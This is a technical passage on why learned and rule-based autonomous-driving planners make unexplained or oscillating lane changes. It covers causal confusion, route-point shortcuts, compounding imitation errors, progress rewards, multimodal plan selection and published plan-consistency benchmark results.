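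Recordings of human driving are of limited help in setting these weights. They show lane changes but not the drivers' reasons for them, a problem TU Delft's lecture *Lateral driving behaviour* summarizes as "no reasoning, only events". *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* uses standard MOBIL values from the literature because its recordings contain too few lane changes to fit new values reliably.

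Written rules also don't cover every case. MOBIL, for example, has no ban on overtaking on the right and leaves out the preparation before a lane change. When Look ran his planners in a simulator with a detailed map, those that searched for their own path cut corners through the oncoming lane. Engineers can add a rule or a penalty for each problem they find, but Nebot and Berrio Perez write that this may take years. Each addition can also interact with existing rules.

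A rule-based planner may not always make the same decision in the same scene. Four of Look's planners use RRT\*, which finds a path by growing a tree of random samples. Unless engineers fix the random numbers, these planners may return different paths for exactly the same scene. Most rule-based planners don't use random sampling and will repeat a decision when they receive identical inputs. This repeatability makes it much easier to find the cause of a lane change afterwards, but it is less help to a driver who wants to know what the car will do next.

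### PDM and the 2023 nuPlan result

The strongest recent evidence for rule-based planners came from nuPlan, a simulator that uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each test, a planner drives through a 15-second scene. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, comfort and obedience to the speed limit, with heavy penalties for leaving the road and for collisions that are the planner's fault. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

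*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. The planner selects the centre line of a sequence of lanes along the route. It forms 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side). It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their present speed and direction, and drives the one with the best score. If even that plan would end in a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

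With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes. The plain IDM scored 77, also higher than the best learned planner in the comparison, which scored 72. PDM-Hybrid, a version with a learned part, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The learned part adjusted only the portion of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car steers by the first two seconds, so the learned part improved the forecast of what a human would do without changing how the car drove.

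Dauner and colleagues list several limits. nuPlan gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, which no real car has. The scoring inside PDM-Closed closely resembles the benchmark's own. PDM also doesn't change lanes, because attempts often ended in collisions while the car was between two lanes. The 2023 result therefore shows that simple rules for staying safely in a lane outperformed the learned planners of the time, but not that rules are better at choosing lanes.

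### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on nuPlan, and planners that combine learning with rules now score highest. The table gives scores that Le Large and colleagues collected. The last column shows scores on interPlan, a set of 80 complex scenes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) explains that the interPlan score includes lane changes towards the goal.

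| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | not listed | 93.8 | not listed |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | hybrid | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

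GIGAFLOW was trained by reinforcement learning and beats PDM-Closed in traffic that reacts to the planner, but its developers have not released the model. FlowDrive still does worse than PDM-Closed, whether or not the traffic reacts to it. *MDG* (2025), which presents another learned planner, also reports that PDM-Closed and other methods with scoring rules do slightly better than its own.

interPlan is more relevant to lane changes, and there PDM-Closed drops to 41. Scores from different papers don't always match, however. Le Large and colleagues give a learned model called Diffusion Planner 24.71 on interPlan, while *G2DP* (2026) gives it 52.90 and another learned model, Flow Planner, 61.82. Until someone runs all of these planners under the same conditions, it is unclear which is best in the scenes that most need lane changes.

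The choice of test scenes and simulated traffic also affects which planner scores higher. One common test set, Test14-hard, consists of the 272 scenes in which PDM did worst, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). As expected, Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed on these scenes when traffic replays its recorded movements, by 76.0 to 65.1. When traffic reacts, PDM-Closed wins even here, by 75.2 to 69.2. It may have an advantage because the reacting traffic follows the IDM, the same formula PDM-Closed uses to build its plans. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with a different simulation, the rule-based planners and a hybrid planner lost points.

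Look's experiment removes the advantage of perfect perception by making his planners use UniAD's detections. He tested them in 436 scenes of HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, though a newer learned model reached 44.9 on the same scenes. The best textbook planner gained most with stationary and oncoming cars. In 80 scenes with a stationary car, it hit the car 13 times and UniAD's planner 31 times, mainly because the textbook planner could search for a way round. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered straight at the test car.

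### Rule-based checks on learned plans

A hybrid planner can use rules to repair a learned plan or to reject it. A rule-based refinement step raises Diffusion Planner's score on Val14 from 82.4 to 92.9 when other traffic reacts to the car. Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, uses rules to reject plans. It runs FlowDrive with post-processing alongside PDM-Closed, and each planner proposes a trajectory at every step. Mosaic applies the same check to both trajectories and discards any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction. It then uses a scoring formula to pick the better remaining trajectory. If neither passes the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

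Each planner on its own caused 25 at-fault collisions on nuPlan, and Mosaic, which combines them, caused 16. Both planners already had a check similar to Mosaic's, but it worked only below 18 km/h and braked about half as hard. Some of the improvement therefore comes from Mosaic's stricter check and harder braking, not from combining the planners.

A check at the start covers only the first two seconds of a five-second lane change like the one described earlier. By then, a car that started in the centre of its lane has moved about 1.2 metres sideways, and its side is about 40 centimetres over the line. The planner repeats the check at every step, and its scoring looks further ahead, but if a conflict appears late and both plans fail, braking in a straight line may leave the car astride two lanes.

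Mosaic records which planner supplied each trajectory and why the check rejected the other, but not why the learned planner proposed a lane change. Because Mosaic chooses again at every step, the car may alternate between the two planners when their scores are close, unless engineers add a switching margin there too. A collision check also can't catch a lane change that is safe but unnecessary, such as a move into an empty lane for no reason.

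## Why a learned policy changes lanes without a visible reason

A learned policy has no written rule that an engineer could check after an odd lane change, so any explanation has to come from its training. The recordings of human driving used to train it may leave out the drivers' reasons for changing lanes, or the policy may have learned a pattern that worked in the recordings but fails on the road. Small steering errors can also build up, and a reward for progress can encourage overtaking that seems pointless to a passenger.

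### Reasons missing from the recording

Suppose 100 drivers pass through scenes that look identical to a car's cameras, and 30 of them change lanes to the right to take the next exit. If the recording shows neither the exit nor the drivers' routes, nothing in the policy's input distinguishes those 30 from the other 70.

If 30 of 100 drivers in the same scene moved right because of destinations the policy cannot see, the best it can do is learn that proportion. Developers often train with log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the driver did. If the policy gives moving right a probability *q*, its total penalty for the 100 drivers is −30 ln *q* − 70 ln(1 − *q*). This is 76.5 when *q* is 10 per cent, 69.3 when it is 50 per cent and 61.1 when it is 30 per cent, which is the minimum. The policy therefore learns a 30 per cent tendency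 to move right with no visible cause. Whether the car acts on that tendency depends on how the software turns probabilities into a plan. An engineer who replays the scene will find no reason for the move, because the tendency came from where the drivers in the training data were going.

One remedy is to add the route to the input. Conditional imitation learning does this with a command such as "turn right", which resolves the ambiguity at junctions, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026). Developers can often reconstruct the command from the rest of the recording, which shows whether the driver took the exit. But the route doesn't explain lane changes made because of a siren, a tailgater or a lane the driver knows is always slow after the bridge.

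Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested how much such hidden reasons matter in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Many CARLA policies learn from an "expert", a rule-based program that reads the exact position of everything from the simulator. The policy gets only sensor data, so its training examples may show the expert braking for a pedestrian the sensors can't detect. Nguyen and colleagues stopped the expert from reacting to road users outside the policy's camera view. They also made it drive more cautiously where sensor data is less reliable, such as at night or in heavy rain.

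With the same network and the same amount of data, the policy's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, the score rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The expert drove no better than before, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

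The experiment made both changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hidden reasons. The changes also mainly affected braking and speed. Developers can't edit what human drivers notice the way they can edit a program's inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations.

### Causal confusion

Even when the recording contains the true reason for an action, the policy may learn a false one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from camera images. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road. The second network's images leave out the dashboard, so it has to learn to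 brake for the pedestrian ahead.

A turn signal could mislead a policy in the same way. Drivers usually signal before they change lanes, so a policy that receives the signal as input could learn to change lanes whenever the signal is on, without learning which traffic conditions justify a change.

A driver's action depends on some features of a scene and not on others. Irrelevant features can still reliably accompany the action, because what happened a moment earlier affects both the present scene and the present action. A policy can mistakenly learn to rely on these features. An open-loop test won't reveal the mistake, because the same pattern appears in every recording, including those that developers set aside for testing. Once the policy drives, its own actions replace the human's, and those features may no longer accompany the right action. Only a policy that relies on the true causes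 of the driver's action is safe from this problem.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a particularly common problem, in which the policy copies its previous action. Suppose a driver changes lanes once every two minutes and the policy makes 36 decisions a second, or 4,320 in that time. The rule "carry on as before" gets only two of them wrong, at the start and end of the lane change, so it is 99.95 per cent accurate even though it ignores traffic. A car following this rule would never start a lane change by itself, but if a steering error pushed it sideways, it might continue into the next lane.

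de Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In each, one network received the normal input and another also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number on the screen. The networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing.

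Driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V show the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two policies drove, however, the one with past positions covered 145 units of distance and had 6.5 collisions, while the other covered 269 units and had 3.4 collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

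De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its input features switched off. Each set of features left on is a guess about which ones are true causes. With 30 features, as in Pong, there are more than a billion such sets, so they tried a sample and used the resulting scores to estimate the value of each feature. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. But testing wrong guesses in real traffic would be dangerous, and they acknowledge that they validated the method only in simplified settings.

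Causal confusion persists in newer models. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) left the car's current speed out of their planner's input because including it did more harm than good in preliminary experiments, which they attribute to causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

Some tests barely penalise a policy for ignoring its surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues compare their camera-based policy with a simple network that uses only the car's own motion and navigation data. In a Waymo test where people rate planned trajectories in difficult real scenes, the simple network scores 7.31, the camera-based policy 7.76 and the human driver 8.10. The gap between the two networks is much wider on NAVSIM v2, which also tests recovery from small deviations. There, the simple network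 scores 12.7 and the camera-based policy 31.4. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) also reports that the usual metric, distance from the recorded path, changes little when researchers remove the perception input.

Developers have tried several ways to keep networks from relying too heavily on the car's own motion. ChauffeurNet, an early driving network, was trained with the car's past motion hidden at random, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). de Haan and colleagues found that this helped in some of their tasks, but less than their own method. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes processing the scene and the car's own motion in separate branches, so that the planner cannot simply bypass the scene. These designs make that shortcut harder to learn, but a network can still learn others.

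### Steering towards the next route point

A policy can learn to use its route as a shortcut. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why the best CARLA policies of the time followed their routes so well, even though they had learned from fixed recordings and should have drifted off course. These policies received their routes as target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

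Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a policy called TransFuser. The version that received the next target point completed 84 per cent of its routes on average and never left them. The version that received only commands such as "turn right" completed 56 per cent and went off route 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, the target-point version planned a path that bent towards the nearest point. The expert in the recordings had always driven through these points, so heading for the next one was nearly always right. Doing so also brought a drifting car back to the centre of its lane.

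This shortcut fails when the next point is far away around a bend. TransFuser and another policy, TCP, cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also draws a map of the road as a side output, which was quite accurate at that moment. The network had evidently encoded where the road went, but its planning component made little use of it.

The researchers suspected a step that averages the network's features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. They replaced it with an attention mechanism, which lets the planner use features from particular places. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. They then added training images from shifted and rotated viewpoints, paired with paths back to the lane, and the rate fell to 0.10.

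This reduced the shortcut but did not remove it. Nguyen and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2023 study, found that a successor to TransFuser still relied too heavily on target points. When the point was in the next lane, the car steered aggressively towards it without responding to other vehicles and obstacles, even in clear weather and light traffic. This is the closest that these experiments come to an unsafe system-initiated lane change. The car was following its route, but it moved over without checking for a gap.

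Nguyen and colleagues blame two features of the design. The network received a single point, which gives too little information about a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change, and it received that point only in a small final component, after it had processed the scene. Removing that component raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next points raised it to 42.1, but this gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. On Bench2Drive, the extra points raised the score more clearly, from 87.3 to 89.3. The changes also led to more route deviations, because a car that had left the route no longer steered sharply back towards the next point.

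Gerstenecker and colleagues found other shortcuts by editing scenes in CARLA. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its errors. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still steered as if the site blocked its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, the planner didn't react. It had learned to respond to cones wherever they stood, probably because its training scenes had so little variety.

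Whether the planner waited for oncoming traffic also depended on the car's own angle. The expert pulled out to pass an obstacle only when there was no oncoming traffic, so in the recordings a car that had begun to turn always carried on. With oncoming traffic present, PlanT 2.0 planned to wait when the car pointed straight ahead, but when the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. A car with this fault would be unlikely to abort a lane change after starting it. However, in the five-second lane change described earlier, a car at 105 km/h turns by only about 2 degrees, so the finding is more relevant to slow manoeuvres around obstacles than to motorways.

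### One plan made from two

Jaeger and colleagues found a second bias in how policies represent their plans. TransFuser outputs a single set of waypoints, which are the car's predicted positions at fixed time intervals. The expert in its training data drove at one of four speeds (0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h), but TransFuser planned speeds across the whole range. Approaching one green light, for example, it planned 20.5 km/h, as though averaging the case where the light stays green with the case where it turns red.

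The averaging helped prevent collisions. When the policy had to choose the single most likely speed, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. When it averaged the four speeds, weighted by its confidence in each, the rate was 0.83. This version steered better and let engineers see how uncertain it was.

Averaging drivers' choices usually gives a reasonable speed, but when they choose different lanes, it gives a position between them. In the example of the 100 drivers, 70 stay where they are and 30 move 3.5 metres to the right. If training penalises the squared error, the best single answer is 1.05 metres to the right, which puts the side of a typical car about 25 centimetres over the line. If it penalises the absolute error, the best answer is to stay in the lane.

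Jaeger and colleagues did not observe such a blend of lanes. Their expert changed lanes only at predefined places, so its path was never ambiguous. Extending their result to lane choice is therefore an inference, and it applies only to policies that output a single plan.

### Errors that build up

Imitation learning shows a policy the situations that good drivers get into. A policy that steers slightly wrong reaches situations that those drivers seldom met, where it has fewer examples and may make a larger error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

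*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

*J* is the expected total cost of a drive with *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The learned policy is π and the expert is π\*. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert encountered.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the bound grows with the square of *T*. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If the policy is completely lost from then on, all *T* − *t* + 1 remaining steps are bad. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every possible *t* gives a total of no more than *T*²ε. For a lane change with 180 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of bad steps is 0.018 if mistakes have no effect on later steps. If the first mistake makes every later step bad, the expected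 number is about 1.6, and the bound is about 3.2.

The argument assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and it allows for the worst case, where the policy never recovers from a mistake. Recovery is impossible in some problems, but a car ten centimetres off centre can normally steer back. For recoverable mistakes, Ross and colleagues give a smaller bound on the extra cost, *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over, and the error rate ε must be measured in situations that the policy itself gets into. If *u* is 5, the extra cost for the lane change is at most 0.09.

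Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the performance gap between a learned policy and the expert need grow only in proportion to *T*, the number of steps, if training uses log loss, the same network acts at every step and can match the expert, and the expert is consistent. If the expert varies, growth with the square of *T* can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Human drivers do vary, as the exit example assumes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in stable systems. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how fast a real car's errors grow.

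Accumulated errors could cause an unexplained lane change by making the car drift half a metre to the left and point slightly left. If 90 of every 100 recorded cars in that position were starting a lane change, the policy will probably plan one too, even if nobody intended the move and the traffic hasn't changed.

Experiments confirm that policies encounter unfamiliar situations when they drive, but they have not confirmed this exact sequence. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that times to collision are much shorter when SimLingo, a camera-based driving policy, drives in the CARLA simulator than in its training data. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests the released model of openpilot, driver-assistance software that people use in real cars, in a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of real roads. The model's plan slows towards a stop. This is a fault in speed rather than lane choice, and it may partly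 reflect differences between the simulator's images and real ones.

The classic fix is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain. After enough rounds, the data covers the policy's own mistakes. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that labelling by hand is slow, so newer methods automate it. *RoG-DAgger* uses a driving program with full access to the simulator as the expert, and *OPTED* (2026) uses a teacher that needs no rendered images, so training takes less compute.

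Other methods treat the recorded human path as the right answer. *Rectify, Don't Regret* trains a policy to return to that path after drifting from it. *Lao Siji* generates a smooth path that brings the car back within two to three seconds. Both should reduce accidental drifting between lanes. But when staying in the lane and overtaking are equally good, they teach the policy to copy the recorded driver's choice without giving it the reason for that choice.

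### Rewards for progress

Reinforcement learning can produce lane changes that increase a policy's reward but make no sense to anyone in the car. Suppose a policy earns 0.1 points for every metre of progress and loses 1 point for the sideways acceleration of a lane change. A lorry ahead is doing 85 km/h and the car could do 90. Over 15 seconds, overtaking gains about 21 metres, or 2.1 points, so the policy overtakes. To a passenger, changing lanes to go 5 km/h faster seems pointless. If the penalty for a lane change were 3 points, the car would stay behind the lorry. The reward also gives the policy no incentive to avoid making other drivers brake unless the designers include a penalty for it, as MOBIL's politeness factor does.

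There is little evidence that rewarding a policy for progress makes it change lanes without a visible reason, and most of that evidence is reasoning about rewards. A direct test would be to train the same policy with several different rewards for progress and count the lane changes under each.

Driving scores can favour the wrong behaviour. Gerstenecker and colleagues observe that a car in CARLA can sometimes improve its score by accelerating away after a crash, because it completes more of the route. Nguyen and colleagues note that on long routes a car can raise the same score by stopping early, before it commits more infractions. Neither group's policy learned from these scores, but a policy trained to maximise them could learn both behaviours.

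*CRAFT* (2026) describes recent methods that fine-tune policies on a score combining progress, safety and comfort. Some calculate the score in simulations where other vehicles don't react, so it leaves out the braking that an overtaking car forces on the driver behind. *CRAFT* therefore corrects the score with results from closed-loop driving.

The training penalties in *Lao Siji* show how a preference for steering can enter a policy, although the training is not reinforcement learning. The benchmark penalises slow driving, so the training never teaches the car to slow down. The training penalties for passing too close to obstacles can bend the planned path but not shorten it, so the policy can reduce them only by steering away. This suits a test in which traffic replays its recorded movements, but on a real road, slowing down is often better.

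### What more data and better routes can fix

Defenders of end-to-end driving reply that these are faults of small models with little data. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that policies trained on millions of hours of fleet driving handle construction zones and other unusual situations they weren't explicitly programmed for. A fleet also supplies corrections, because when a driver cancels a bad lane change, the developer gets an example of what to do in a situation the policy created, much as in DAgger. The developer gets no correction, however, when a driver tolerates a needless lane change.

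Controlled experiments partly support this reply. Jaeger and colleagues tripled their training data by driving the same routes again with different traffic, and the average driving score rose from 54 to 60. But the scores of the models trained on more data varied by about 6 points between training runs, and collisions with vehicles fell only from 0.79 to 0.73 per kilometre. Nguyen and colleagues gained more than 11 points on a different benchmark by improving the demonstrations while keeping the amount of data fixed. The gains aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that the content of the data matters as well as the quantity.

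Some of the benefit of training data is also limited to the places it covers. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their policy without any data from a large CARLA town, it scored 4.0 there, compared with 14.7 when the training data included the town. PlanT 2.0's score in the same town dropped from 28.6 to 13.4, though its reduced training set was also less varied.

More data of the same kind cannot show why a driver changes lanes. With 100 recorded drivers, the estimate that 30 per cent move right has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 drivers, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, but the policy still has no information about which drivers want the exit. Route input can provide that information, so improving it would help more than adding data. The experiments with target points show that developers also have to get the design right, because a policy can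 follow the route at the expense of everything else.

### From research models to cars on sale

Almost all of these measurements come from research models in simulators. The openpilot result comes from a released product but doesn't involve lane changes. The causes suggested for Tesla's system and other commercial policies are inferences, some better supported than others.

Missing reasons are the cause most likely to affect commercial systems. The problem can arise whenever a policy starts by imitating human drivers, as commercial ones usually do, and the recordings omit some of what those drivers knew. Imitation can also let errors accumulate, but the later reinforcement learning stage should reduce this because the policy then practises in situations that its own actions create.

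The shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 may carry over less well to systems trained on human driving. PlanT 2.0 learned them from a program that drives the same way every time, in a simulator with few kinds of obstacle, while a commercial fleet records millions of people on real roads. Human recordings should therefore contain fewer rigid patterns for a model to exploit, but more unexplained variation.

Whether the target-point shortcut affects cars on sale depends on how their networks receive the route, which Tesla has not published. Jaeger and colleagues studied cars driving below 35 km/h with perfectly mapped points, and warn that real maps may be less accurate. If a commercial policy steered towards target points, a map error of one lane's width would put the next point in the neighbouring lane. The car would then change lanes on a clear road, and its camera footage would not explain why.

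## Why a plan can switch between staying and changing

A policy may give almost equal scores to staying in the lane and moving to the next one. Each option is a mode, one of several distinct plausible plans for the same scene. The car's next move depends on how the software turns the two modes into one plan. It can average them, select the one with the higher score or draw one at random.

### Averaging, selecting and sampling

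Averaging the two options gives a position between the lanes, as in the earlier exit example. If the centre of the next lane is 3.5 metres to the left and both options have equal weight, the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 metres, which puts the middle of the car on the lane line. As the weight on changing lanes rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the planned position drifts from 1.05 to 2.45 metres instead of jumping between lanes, and the car straddles the line throughout.

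Selecting the top-scoring mode always gives a complete manoeuvre, but a small change in the scores can switch the plan from one manoeuvre to the other. Suppose staying in the lane leads by 0.02 on average, and the lead is normally distributed across plans with a standard deviation of 0.04. Changing lanes then scores higher in about 31 per cent of plans. With an average lead of 0.12, it scores higher in only about 1 plan in 740. The plan is therefore likely to switch mainly when either manoeuvre would be acceptable, as in many discretionary lane changes.

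A policy that samples picks a mode at random according to its learned probabilities. In the earlier exit example, it has a 30 per cent chance of choosing to change lanes, so two independent plans disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. At a realistic ten plans a second, the rate *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) uses to replay a real crash, the policy switches about 4.2 times a second on average. A policy that always picks the most likely mode would never switch if the probability it gave to staying remained at 70 per cent.

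The figure of 4.2 switches a second applies only if successive plans are independent, and real plans are correlated. Successive camera images are nearly identical, and some planners carry information over from one plan to the next. If the planner keeps the previous choice 95 per cent of the time and draws afresh otherwise, the rate falls to 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.21 switches a second, or about one every five seconds, which is still roughly one per lane change.

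Passengers can notice slow switching more than fast switching. On the five-second curve described earlier, the car moves sideways by only 3 millimetres in the first tenth of a second, so a plan that lasts no longer than that has little effect. If plans alternate this fast, the car responds to roughly their average. A plan that lasts a full second moves the car 33 centimetres and leaves it moving sideways at 0.65 metres per second, so passengers will probably feel a swerve when the plan reverses.

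The car's own movement may also stop the plan from switching. A car that has drifted towards the next lane may plan to continue into it, as with accumulated steering errors. If so, switching should be most likely at the start of a lane change, when the car is still near the centre of its lane.

### How planners represent several modes

Many planners score a fixed number of candidate trajectories. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced MomAD, a planner with 18 candidates, six for each of the commands "left", "right" and "straight". In training, the candidate closest to the human driver's path counts as correct and the others as wrong. This avoids averaging paths in different lanes, but the choice can flip when two scores are close. It can also flip when the navigation command changes, because the planner then chooses from a different set of six.

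Diffusion planners start from random numbers and turn them into a trajectory by removing noise in several steps. If the software draws new random numbers for every plan, the planner can stay in its lane one time and change lanes the next, even in the same scene. Reusing the same numbers removes this source of variation, but a small difference in the image may still change the decision.

Other planners build a trajectory one piece, or token, at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A different early choice can therefore change the rest of the manoeuvre. This happens most easily if the planner samples the tokens, but it can also happen if the planner always picks the most probable token and the top two are nearly tied.

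Some planners combine all three methods. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, describe one that generates 64 proposals step by step, corrects each by diffusion and drives the one with the highest predicted score. They create extra training examples by bending the recorded path in many ways and simulating the results against recorded traffic, then match good alternatives to different proposals. When several corrections would suit one proposal, training uses only the closest, so the network doesn't learn their average.

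The 64 candidates may represent fewer than 64 manoeuvres. The alternatives that Rao and colleagues keep for a scene need to differ by only 25 centimetres on average. A switch between two candidates that close may be imperceptible, unlike a switch between lanes, so counting changed candidates would exaggerate the problem.

A planner that states its decision in words may not act on it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examines one such planner, MindDrive, in a simulated scene with a pedestrian crossing. In all five frames examined, MindDrive states that it is keeping to a slow or moderate speed, but its planned positions have the car accelerating, and the car hits the pedestrian. Similarly, a planner could state the same lane decision in every frame while its trajectory keeps changing. *Commit2Drive* trains its own planner to follow both the human driver's decisions and alternatives to them. Without the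 training examples for the alternatives, its measure of mismatch between decision and trajectory rises from 2 to 25 per cent.

### Momentum-aware planning

MomAD is designed to prevent flips by comparing new candidates with the previous plan. Each candidate is a series of positions half a second apart, covering three or six seconds. Because the car has moved since the last plan, the software first converts the old plan and the candidates to the same coordinates. It then calculates the Hausdorff distance between the old plan and each candidate. To do this, it measures the distance from every point in one plan to the nearest point in the other and takes the largest of these distances. It repeats this in the opposite direction and keeps the larger of the two results.

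The candidate with the smallest Hausdorff distance is the best match. If the old plan led into the left lane, a candidate that continues left will normally match better than one that stays. MomAD combines the network's internal representation of the best match with those from the previous planning step, generates a new set of candidates and selects the one with the highest score. So the old plan influences the new one but doesn't determine it. During training, Song and colleagues also add noise to the features of detected objects, so that small perception errors disturb the plan less.

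The matching formula, as published, may work poorly on motorways. At 105 km/h, a car travels 14.6 metres in the half second between points, and the new plan reaches that much further than the old one. This extra distance can outweigh the 3.5 metres between lanes. A candidate that stays in the lane but drives 1 metre per second slower could then match better than one that continues the lane change at full speed. Comparing only the period that both plans cover would avoid this.

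Song and colleagues also proposed a measure of plan consistency, called Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC):

TPC = (1/*N*) × √(Σ *m* × (new plan − previous plan)²)

*N* is the number of recorded trajectories in the test set, and *m* restricts the comparison to the period that both plans cover. A lower value means that successive plans agree more closely. The formula as printed can't quite be the one used for the published results. If every plan shifted by the same distance, the formula would give that distance divided by the square root of *N*, which would be tiny for thousands of plans. The published values, mostly between 0.3 and 3 metres, look like ordinary average distances.

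The main tests used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, including 150 for validation. Since most of these drives go straight, Song and colleagues also selected 17 scenes with turns, containing 680 samples. They compared MomAD with SparseDrive, an earlier planner that selects the top-scoring candidate regardless of its previous plan.

MomAD made little difference to three-second plans. The average TPC over one, two and three seconds fell from 0.57 to 0.54 metres, while the collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.09 per cent. A collision in this test means the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. At six seconds, TPC fell from 1.99 to 1.61 metres on all drives and from 2.90 to 1.93 metres on the turns.

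In the paper's results, the collision rate on the turns also fell from 2.57 to 2.31 per cent. This is a drop of 0.26 percentage points, or about a tenth, although the abstract gives the reduction as 26 per cent.

These tests are open-loop, but Song and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Adding MomAD's method to SparseDrive raised the share of successful routes from 16.71 to 18.11 per cent, or about three more routes. With another planner, VAD, the share rose from 15.00 to 17.44 per cent, or about five more. SparseDrive's score for smooth driving also rose, from 48.63 to 51.20. These results are better evidence than the open-loop tests that steadier plans make the car drive more steadily, though the improvement is small and the test doesn't isolate lane changes.

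### Newer results on plan consistency

Several planners published in 2026 also reuse old plans, but more selectively. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an old plan only if the navigation command is unchanged and the recording has no break. It also discards the part of the old plan that has already elapsed and compares positions at the same future moments, which removes the overhang. StableDrive, presented in *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), learns how much weight to give the previous plan in each situation.

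| Planner | TPC at 4 s (m) | TPC at 5 s (m) | TPC at 6 s (m) | Collision rate at 6 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.99 | 2.33 |
| MomAD, as published | 1.19 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 2.13 |
| MomAD, retrained for the StableDrive study | 1.05 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| MomADv2 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 1.61 | 2.03 |
| StableDrive | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.78 |

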